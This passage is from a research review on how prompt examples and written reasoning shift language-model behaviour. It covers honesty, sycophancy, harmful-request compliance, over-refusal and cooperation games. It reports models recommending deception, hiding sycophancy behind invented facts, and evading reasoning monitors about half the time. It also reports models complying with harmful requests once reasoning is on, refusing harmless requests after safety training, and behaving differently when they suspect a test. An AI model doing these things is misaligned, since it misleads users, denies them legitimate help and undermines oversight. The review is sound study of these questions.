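Measurements inside models support the idea mainly for fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training on bad data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models. Directly strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's responses misaligned. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that examples in the prompt can shift the same internal directions for traits such as "evil" as training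 does. But when Liu and colleagues looked for a direction behind misalignment caused by the prompt in one open model, changing the activations along it did not reliably change the model's conduct.

### Inferring a rule from the prompt

A model might instead infer that the prompt is a request for, say, reckless answers, and comply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would predict their main pattern, in which the model continues whichever kind of advice it is shown, harmful or sensible, though a higher-priority instruction can override the request.

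Berczi and colleagues accept something similar for their own experiment. A reader had seen Llama comment that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing, and that taking on a character from examples is "largely role-play". They still regard role-play as a way of selecting a character, but think the model often recognises that the user wants it to play a part.

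One of Zhao and colleagues' tests also supports the explanation that the model infers a rule from the examples. With six good examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn of MT-Bench. When the researchers shifted the answers by one so that each followed the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples. The prompt still contained the same six helpful answers in the same polite style, so a model that only recognised a helpful assistant by its manner should have scored much higher. Llama seems to have picked up the mismatch between questions and answers, much as larger models pick up flipped labels.

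In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that fine-tuning changes a model's overall character. They trained four models on insecure code and scored how evil their responses were to 2,000 ordinary user requests. Responses were less evil the further the request was from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations (average correlation −0.745). This looks more like gradual generalisation from the training data than a wholesale change of character. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that how far misalignment spreads after fine-tuning depends more on the task than on the topic.

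Li and colleagues then put eight openly evil demonstrations in the prompts of the original models. Evil responses no longer declined with distance, and the average correlation was +0.429. They take this as a sign that prompting produces a general change of persona and that fine-tuning does something else.

The comparison is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The eight demonstrations answered broad questions unrelated to insecure code, yet Li and colleagues appear to have measured distance from the insecure code in both cases. There was no reason for the demonstrations' effect to fade with that distance, because the prompt contained no insecure code. Even a properly matched test could not distinguish an evil character from a general rule to give evil answers, because either would spread across subjects.

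### What either explanation means for "already learned" and "correct"

The two explanations overlap, since "answer as this person would" gives the model both a rule and a character. To follow it, the model needs to know how the person would answer questions the prompt doesn't cover. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, Grok followed examples of bad advice by recommending that all convicted criminals be executed immediately. Eight answers about money or sport contain no policy on crime, so the model must have drawn on its training to extend them to that subject.

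If examples select a character the model already learned in pretraining, this is consistent with the claim that prompting draws only on learned behaviour. It contradicts the claim that prompting moves a model only towards correct behaviour, because the characters learned in pretraining include reckless advisers and dictators as well as helpful assistants. If the model instead infers a rule from the examples, the rule may be new to it, although it learned in training how to find and apply rules. Nothing in that process favours good rules over bad ones.

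A better test would use bad examples that support one narrow rule but also fit a recognisable kind of person. If examples of reckless financial advice made a model more dishonest or cruel as well as more reckless, a change of character would be the more natural explanation. If they only made the model recommend larger risks in other areas, an inferred rule would be enough to explain the result. Liu and colleagues' misalignment score can't be used to tell these outcomes apart, because it combines every kind of bad conduct in a single number.

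## The effect of reasoning on honesty and on harmful requests

Written reasoning can also change what a model does, even when the prompt contains no examples. Researchers isolate its effect by comparing the same model's responses to the same prompts with and without reasoning. In these experiments, reasoning has made models more honest in everyday dilemmas but has also made several models more likely to help with harmful requests.

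### Dilemmas in which honesty has a price

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which telling the truth means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate did. The user can accept the praise, or credit the teammate and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model has to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, marked A and B in random order.

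The researchers measured direct answers by reading the probabilities of A and B immediately after the dilemma. For reasoned answers, they first had the model write 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or as many as it chose. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, as well as Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model from Google.

When the models answered directly, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, though less strongly as its downside grew. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest, but the length of its reasoning hardly mattered. These results cover what a model recommends, and it might act differently if it faced the downside itself.

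Amplification of an honest default cannot fully explain this result, although it appears to. The 80% is the share of honest answers across many dilemmas, not the probability of honesty in any one of them. If reasoning only amplified the most likely answer to each dilemma, it would reinforce the deceptive answers too, and the share would stay at 80%. For the share to rise, some answers must change from deceptive to honest. Yuan and colleagues found changes in both directions, and since the models chose honesty more often overall, more answers must have changed to honesty than away from it.

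Some direct answers may have been easy to reverse because they partly reflected the order of the options. The models leaned towards whichever option came last, and reasoning increased honesty most when the deceptive option was last. But reasoning also increased honesty in nearly all tests where the honest option was last, so the order can't explain the whole effect.

Reasoning changed different models' answers on different dilemmas. When it changed at least one of two models' answers to a dilemma from deceptive to honest, it did so for both in only 17% of cases, on average across pairs of models. This suggests that the changes depend more on the model than on the dilemma.

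### Predicting the decision from the reasoning

If a model reasons its way to a decision, a reader should be able to predict the decision from the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested this by cutting off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning just before it revealed the decision, then asking Gemini 3 Flash to predict the decision. Half of the reasoning samples led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, although the samples averaged almost 1,000 words.

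In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask whether the babysitter or the child ate it. Gemma listed the pros and cons of each answer at length without clearly favouring either. It then recommended that the babysitter falsely claim to have eaten the sandwich, to protect the child and keep the job.

The reasoning revealed more than the researchers suggest when they describe the 53% as no better than chance. A reader who learned nothing from the reasoning would predict deception equally often for honest and deceptive recommendations. Gemini predicted it for 53% of the deceptive recommendations and only 3% of the honest ones, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. The reasoning apparently revealed the deception in about half of the deceptive recommendations, and Gemini assumed honesty for the rest.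 Someone who monitored this reasoning for signs of deception would raise few false alarms but miss nearly half of the deceptive recommendations.

### Whether honesty is the more stable answer

Because the content of the reasoning often did not point to the decision, Yuan and colleagues propose another explanation for why reasoning increases honesty. They suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, meaning that small disturbances easily turn them into honest ones. As a model writes, its activations move through many states and are more likely to end up in the larger, more stable region that produces honest answers.

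Three tests seemed to support this. The researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the activations while the model reasoned. Each of these changed deceptive answers to honest ones at a higher rate than it changed honest answers to deceptive ones.

However, sampling again would give this result even if deception were not especially unstable. Suppose a model gives the honest answer to every dilemma in 80% of samples. If the first sample is deceptive, the next will be honest 80% of the time, but if the first is honest, the next will be deceptive only 20% of the time. Deceptive answers then seem four times as fragile just because they are rarer. The ratio is the same if some dilemmas produce more deception than others, because in random pairs of samples, a change from deceptive to honest is as likely as the reverse. The same problem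 probably affects the rewording test. The noise may also have acted like drawing a new sample, since it mostly had no significant effect when the models answered directly.

Other tests provide better evidence. The researchers interrupted the reasoning after every sentence and asked for an answer. In half the cases, reasoning had changed the answer from honest to deceptive, and in the other half it had done the reverse. Gemma 3 4B kept to honest answers for longer stretches than to deceptive ones, even when its final answer recommended deception.

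They also took the activations from two pieces of reasoning that led to the same recommendation and moved gradually from one set to the other. With Olmo 3 7B, the recommendation's probability stayed above 50% along every path between honest answers, but along only half of the paths between deceptive ones. With Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 100% and 84%. The smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no difference until the researchers added noise. The account therefore has some support, but not equally in every model.

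Part of the increase in honesty also came from the prompt rather than the written reasoning. When an answer became honest with reasoning, the instruction to deliberate had often been enough to change it before the model wrote anything.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also be dishonest by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a wrong answer suggested by either the user or a Stanford professor.

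Reasoning usually made the models less sycophantic. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a suggestion, it adopted a wrong answer suggested by a professor 84% of the time when it answered directly and 21% of the time when it reasoned first. But reasoning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic, raising that rate from 16% to 25%.

Reasoning could also hide sycophancy. In some responses, a model reached the suggested answer through a calculation error, an invented fact or a one-sided argument, so it appeared to have reached the answer independently.

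Longer reasoning does not reliably help here. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, and found only a weak, inconsistent correlation between reasoning length and sycophantic answers. The models determined the length themselves in that analysis, whereas Yuan's team set it.

### "Let's think step by step" and harmful questions

Soon after chain-of-thought prompting was introduced, researchers found evidence that reasoning could make models less safe. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked three GPT-3 models 200 harmful questions, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". The newest model, text-davinci-003, discouraged the harmful behaviour in 78% of its responses without the instruction and 25% with it. The two older models each discouraged it in 19% of responses without the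 instruction, and in 18% and 15% with it.

For text-davinci-003, these averages show that the most likely kind of response changed on at least 6% of the questions, and it probably changed on many more. Discouragement could average 78% only if it was the likelier response to at least 56% of the questions, and it could average 25% only if it was the likelier response to at most half of them.

The wording of the instruction may have caused part of the drop, because it seems to have set the format of the answer as well as prompting the model to reason. Many of the questions asked how to do something harmful, and the "steps" in the responses were often steps for doing it. When the researchers asked how to make a bomb, text-davinci-003 began a numbered list about choosing the type of device and gathering materials.

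Reasoning also led to more stereotyped answers in some models. One question described a Mormon man and a Hindu man talking about their families, and asked which had more than one wife. The right answer was that there was not enough information. With reasoning, a model wrote that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. Across three tests of this kind, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of right answers by about 18 percentage points for text-davinci-002 but raised it by about two for text-davinci-003. When the prompt also told the models not to rely on stereotypes, step-by-step reasoning lowered the share by about 12 points for text-davinci-002 and only about one for text-davinci-003.

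### Switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3

Some newer models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used this setting to test four Qwen3 models on three sets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of harmful responses with reasoning off and then on.

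| Model | HEx-PHI, 300 requests | HarmBench, 200 requests | AgentHarm, 52 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 13.5% → 22.6% | 25.0% → 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 14.5% → 19.0% | 23.1% → 26.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 10.5% → 15.3% | 17.3% → 21.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 4.5% → 30.2% | 13.5% → 28.9% |

The share rose in all 12 comparisons, though some of the differences on AgentHarm amount to only two or three requests. In one case, the user wanted a trading strategy for GameStop shares that would multiply profits tenfold and ignore the risks. Qwen3-4B refused with reasoning off, but started working out what the user needed with reasoning on.

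Other researchers found smaller or less consistent effects. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 30.9% to 41.5% for Qwen3-32B, and by three to six percentage points for two smaller models. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer.

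### Why amplification cannot explain a threefold rise

Qwen3-32B gave a harmful response to 7.6% of the HEx-PHI requests with reasoning off and to 23.1% with reasoning on. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each response was in effect the model's greedy one. At least 15.5% of the requests, or about 46 of the 300, must therefore have gone from a harmless response to a harmful one.

Greedy responses can exaggerate small shifts in probability, but amplification could not triple the rate of harmful sampled responses either. If an average of 7.6% of responses are harmful, then harmful responses can be the likelier kind for at most 15.2% of requests, because each of those requests has at least a 50% chance of a harmful response. Amplification could at most make harmful responses certain on those requests while making them rarer on all the others, so the average could at most double.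 On HarmBench, the rate rose almost sevenfold.

Two possibilities remain. Reasoning might raise the chance of a harmful response from 7.6% to 23.1% on every request, so that a harmless response would always remain more likely. Or it might leave most requests unaffected and turn near-certain refusal into near-certain compliance on about one in six. The averages would be the same, but only the second possibility involves reversals. To tell them apart, researchers need many responses to each request, both with and without reasoning.

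Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, collected data of this kind for four other models. They sampled 32 responses in each mode to each of 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which looked suspicious. Four automatic classifiers judged whether each response was a refusal. The majority response was the same in both modes on 70–97% of the prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

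With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model consistently improved at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The three models that complied more became less safe in one respect, but they also refused fewer people with legitimate questions.

Most of the reasoning had little influence on the decision. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations usually led to the same outcome, which fits the finding that probes can often predict an answer early. In 15–34% of the responses, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had no significant effect on the final response. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a different pattern in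 some models, where an internal signal for refusal stayed strong early in the reasoning but dropped sharply before the final answer.

### How reasoning could weaken refusal

Yan, Xu and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside Qwen3-4B. When reasoning is off, the text still contains a block marked for reasoning, but it is empty. They found that some attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on) focused on this empty block when the model was about to respond to a harmful request. When reasoning was on, an example head focused on the word "assistant" instead.

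With reasoning off, a probe at the position of the empty reasoning block could distinguish requests Qwen3-4B would refuse from those it would fulfil. Disabling the attention heads that focused there weakened the internal refusal signal more than disabling random heads did. Within written reasoning, the signals for refusing and fulfilling a request overlapped, but the signals for harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separate in both modes. With reasoning on, the model apparently still registered that a request was harmful, but this was less strongly connected to refusal.

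On this account, the empty block may itself be a cue to refuse. If so, turning reasoning on both removes that cue and adds written steps, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the steps. The mechanism may also differ in Qwen3-32B, where the rise in harmful responses was much larger.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter too. Yan's team identified three habits that save effort, such as looking for quick confirmation without reconsidering a first response. They began the reasoning of eight models with sentences that either encouraged or discouraged these habits. Encouraging them led to more harmful responses in 19 of 24 comparisons, with an average difference of about 10 points.

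### Training models to reason about safety rules

Developers can also train models to use their reasoning for safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes *deliberative alignment*, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, in which developers give a reasoning model written rules for different categories of request and collect reasoning that applies those rules. They then train a model on that reasoning, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The survey reports that the method outperformed earlier ones. SafeChain and STAR-1 later took a similar approach with curated examples of safety reasoning, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) has a model write its own examples.

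Ri and colleagues tested several of these later methods. The table shows how often two models complied with harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. RAPO, another of the methods, rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful complied | Qwen3-8B: harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful complied | GPT-OSS-20B: harmless refused |
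|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |

All three methods made Qwen3-8B refuse far more harmful prompts, but also many more harmless ones. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

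Ri's team concludes that such training generally trades one kind of error for the other instead of reducing both. That seems too pessimistic for RAPO on Qwen3-8B, where refusals rose by 52 points on harmful prompts and by 29 on harmless ones, which suggests that the model also got somewhat better at telling them apart. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, STAR-1 greatly increased compliance with harmful prompts, and RAPO made both kinds of error more common. Safety reasoning that helps one model can evidently replace better behavior in another.

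A short cue can have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers made Olmo-3-7B-Think begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first", its compliance with harmful prompts fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. For Qwen3-8B, the same cue lowered compliance with harmful prompts only from 86.9% to 68.2%.

Models can also learn to write safety reasoning without fully changing how they behave. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that models trained on a stronger model's safety reasoning could retain unsafe behaviour from their base model. Conversely, a model can reason unsafely and still give a safe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes addressing this by rewarding both the reasoning and the answer.

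Comparing a model before and after training doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning when it answers, because the training may also have changed its direct answers. Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on and off comes closer to measuring the effect of reasoning itself. Reasoning made that model refuse more often, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to apply safety rules as it reasoned.

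### Why the effects go in opposite directions

The model family alone can't explain why reasoning increased honesty in Yuan's tests but increased harmful responses in Yan's, because both teams tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and about 30 billion parameters. However, Yuan's main results come from versions without special training in long reasoning, while Yan's come from models with a built-in reasoning mode.

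A dilemma presents an honest and a deceptive option, so reasoning about it naturally includes the case for honesty, but a harmful request presents only a goal, and a model trained to solve problems may use its reasoning to work out how to achieve it. In Shaikh's experiment, only 13% of the reasoning examined in harmful responses showed any hesitation. Training can change this by giving the model rules to consider, as deliberative alignment does, so the same instruction to reason may bring out different habits in different models.

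The measures differ as well. A model that becomes more willing to help will look less safe on a test that contains only harmful requests, but more useful on a test of unnecessary refusals. Studies also define failure differently. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B failed on 41.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, which used a classifier to detect harmful content. It failed on 85.7% in the tests by Ri and colleagues, who counted any response other than a refusal as a failure. Reasoning could lead a model to respond more often but with less dangerous content, which would make it look safer under the first measure and less safe under the second.

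## The effect of reasoning on moral choices and cooperation

People disagree about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and about whether to pay into a common pot when others may not. Some researchers have argued that reasoning makes models more likely to weigh up lives or points in these cases instead of following a norm such as sharing or never killing. Much of the evidence comes from comparing two models that differ in training as well as in whether they reason. When the same model answers with and without reasoning, the effect can be just as large, but it varies much more.

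### Paying into a common pot

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, on a *public goods game*. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot, without knowing what the others will do. The pot doubles, and all four players share it equally, including any who contributed nothing.

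| Other players who contribute | Total for a player who contributes | Total for a player who keeps the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Suppose three players contribute and the fourth does not. The pot grows from 300 to 600 and everyone receives 150, so the fourth player finishes with 250. A player always earns 50 more by keeping the points than by contributing them, but each player gets 200 if all four contribute and only 100 if none do. The prompt did not specify whose points the model should care about, so there was no correct choice.

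GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 runs when it decided in a single step, but in only 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop came with the first five or six steps. The researchers asked the same question many times, so the percentages estimate the probability of a single choice and show a clear reversal. In one run, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out and compared the results of each option, and then considered, without being asked, how to protect its self-interest.

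In a second test, GPT-4o answered, then was asked to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7%. This is weaker evidence, because asking a model to respond again can suggest that its first answer was wrong, and GPT-4o had nearly always chosen to contribute at first, so a changed answer would usually mean less cooperation. Asking it to answer again without the instruction to reflect would have been a useful control.

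### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Li and Shirado then compared four reasoning models with similar models that did not reason. The table covers the three cooperation games. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to give 100 points to the other, who receives double that amount. In the dictator game, a player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say.

| Models | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Dictator game, average points given |
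|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41 → 32 |

The reasoning model was less cooperative in every comparison. But o1 was trained differently from GPT-4o, and that training could have changed its choices even without reasoning. The same is true of the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs. Only the Claude comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning, and there reasoning reduced cooperation by just four and six points in the first two games. GPT-4o's fall to 33% suggests that reasoning could explain much of the gap between it and o1, but Claude's results show that the effect is not always so large.

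The other three games tested whether models would give up points to punish unfairness, which a self-interested player would not do in a single round. The results were mixed. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the taker 98% of the time and o1 only 59%, but DeepSeek-R1 did so slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. R1 also rejected any offer below about 22 points out of 100, on average, though a player who cared only about points would accept any offer.

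Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 models. Free-riding paid each o1 model best in any single round but left its group poorer. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

### Seven models with and without reasoning

In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven open models played four repeated games against copies of themselves. Each model sometimes reasoned before deciding and sometimes gave only a decision. The prompt showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. The table gives the cooperation rates when the prompt showed no past rounds, first without reasoning and then with it.

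| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods, three players |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9% → 2.7% | 0% → 8.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% → 47.4% | 16.0% → 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% → 42.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 36.0% | 100% → 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 54.4% | 100% → 3.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 81.7% | 94.9% → 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 37.2% | 33.8% → 11.2% |

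In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning reduced cooperation in all seven models and made defection the likelier choice in five. In the public goods game it reduced cooperation in five, and the two Llama models went from always contributing to almost never doing so. (The GPT-OSS models reason by default, so asking them for only a decision may not have stopped them.)

Unlike Li and Shirado's prompt, this one included an instruction for the models to maximise their own total payoff in the long run, so reasoning may have made them better at following that instruction. With one past round visible, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, even with reasoning, which fits this explanation. A self-interested player has good reason to cooperate if the other player can see that move and respond in kind, but little reason if neither can see what the other did.

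Longer histories gave more mixed results. With 80 past rounds visible, reasoning lowered cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, raised it in four and left it unchanged in seven. The largest drop was for Llama-3.3-70B in a game about trust, from 100% to 6.9%. Reasoning raised Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game from 0% to 53%, though Liu and colleagues emphasise drops like Llama's.

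The researchers suggest that models use their reasoning to list past betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify. When they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, the models cooperated much more. Past moves in a prompt may therefore work partly like demonstrations, by showing the model how the players behave.

The kind of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits, using only examples from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. Still, the result suggests that reasoning doesn't always make a model selfish.

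### Evidence from newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Turning on the reasoning mode hardly affected cooperation in two of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one mode and 39.8% in the other, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5% with reasoning on. However, the models also wrote visible text about their decisions with the mode off, so the test compared different amounts of reasoning and didn't include a condition with no reasoning.

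The differences between developers were far larger. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that gap may come from differences in opponents, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. Even so, Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation than reasoning ability did.

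The last round of a ten-round game is a good test of whether a model calculates its own interest, because nobody can punish a defection afterward. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Both models wrote about their decisions, so writing out reasons does not by itself lead a model to the self-interested choice.

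Reasoning can also favour cooperation when cooperating is in the model's own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 with models that did not reason. The reasoning models responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", in which cooperation is best for the individual too, while the other models did not always cooperate. This is again a comparison of differently trained models, and each model was run only once in each condition of that game.

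In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 withheld help that it could have given at no loss to itself, which is hard to explain as calculation. Its private reasoning used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times, though the task involved no trading, so the model seems to have treated a shared task as a bargaining problem. GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned about withholding help but also did badly, because it was not good enough at the task.

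### Choosing whom a car should save

A model that calculates usually keeps more for itself in the games, but it may save more people in a dilemma about other people's lives. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Their 640 scenarios varied the size of the groups and the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people in them.

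Each model either reasoned before deciding or decided first and then explained its choice. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the choice, so the comparison is between reasoned and direct answers. A model scored 0 if it always saved the smaller group and 1 if it always saved the larger one. Reasoning first raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.79.

Samway and colleagues also classified the reasons the models gave. *Consequentialist* reasons appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, and *deontological* reasons appeal to duties or rules, such as treating people equally. Their scores imply that about 62% of the reasons given after a decision were consequentialist, compared with 53% of those given before it. Models that reasoned before deciding thus gave a larger share of deontological reasons, even though they chose to save the larger group more often.

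The classification partly explains this. It counts the belief that all lives have equal value as deontological, but that belief is also a reason to save five people instead of one, and models that cited it more often also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before a decision generally favours deontological reasons, but in their averages consequentialist reasons were still slightly more common.

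They then paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models. All six scored higher than their counterparts for saving the larger group, and five gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons. But the ordinary models also reasoned before deciding, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning. In four of the pairs, the models also differed in training. In one of these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.58 and a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.87. Each of the other two pairs was a single Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off and on. Their scores rose only from 0.92 to 0.94 and from 0.95 to 1.00, though they had little room to rise.

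### The trolley and the footbridge

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian answer in both cases is to sacrifice the one person, because that saves the most lives. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave this answer more often than GPT-4o, and asked whether smarter models become more utilitarian.

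In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. The original prompt contained the problem's name but no description, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich added three other wordings and asked each question 100 times.

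GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley problem question only 14% of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes at least 99% of the time when given a description of the scene or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The reasoning models answered yes at least 86% of the time on every wording, but so did GPT-4o-mini, which lacks built-in reasoning.

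The footbridge results showed more of a difference. The table gives the share of answers in favour of pushing.

| Model | Original wording | "No" offered before "Yes" | Scene described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o answered "No" in 97–100% of runs on all four wordings. The reasoning models gave many more utilitarian answers when the prompt described the scene, but they often refused to answer the original question. Offering "No" first changed many of those refusals to "No" answers. For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% and "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%.

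GPT-4o-mini's 92% rate of yes answers is hard to interpret because the model also answered yes 91% of the time on another version of the trolley problem, in which "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. Some of its answers may therefore reflect a bias toward the word. Results also changed over time, with GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the original trolley question falling from 30% to 14% in nine days, though the model version was the same.

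These results don't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the prompt gave GPT-4o no chance to reason and nobody tested o3 without its reasoning. The o3 models would sometimes push, which might be due to reasoning or might be due to differences in their training, including what they learned about when to refuse.

### Whether the stated reasons match the choice

A model's moral reasoning may also not match its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. Another model graded the models' justifications on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some models gave justifications at the two highest stages for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages.

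Across all the models, however, stated reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models. Kohlberg's stages are also an awkward measure of choices, because they describe how someone justifies a decision, and people at the same stage can decide differently.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not significantly change the average stage of the justifications, which was 5.20 without the request and 5.48 with it. It may still have affected the choices. In Samway's scenarios, reasoning first changed both the choices and the stated reasons, in directions that seem to conflict.

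Written reasoning can also leave out why a model behaves as it does. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), the model GLM 5.3 treated one kind of partner differently than other models did, but its reasoning did not clearly give the relevant fact about that partner as the reason. The possibility of being evaluated came up in 19% of GLM 5.3's ordinary responses and 27% of those in which its actions were public. A model that treats a situation as a test may cooperate more or less than it would in real use.

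### What remains of the claim

The table separates comparisons within one model from comparisons between differently trained models. The second group can't show how much of any difference comes from written reasoning.

| Comparison | Same model? | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
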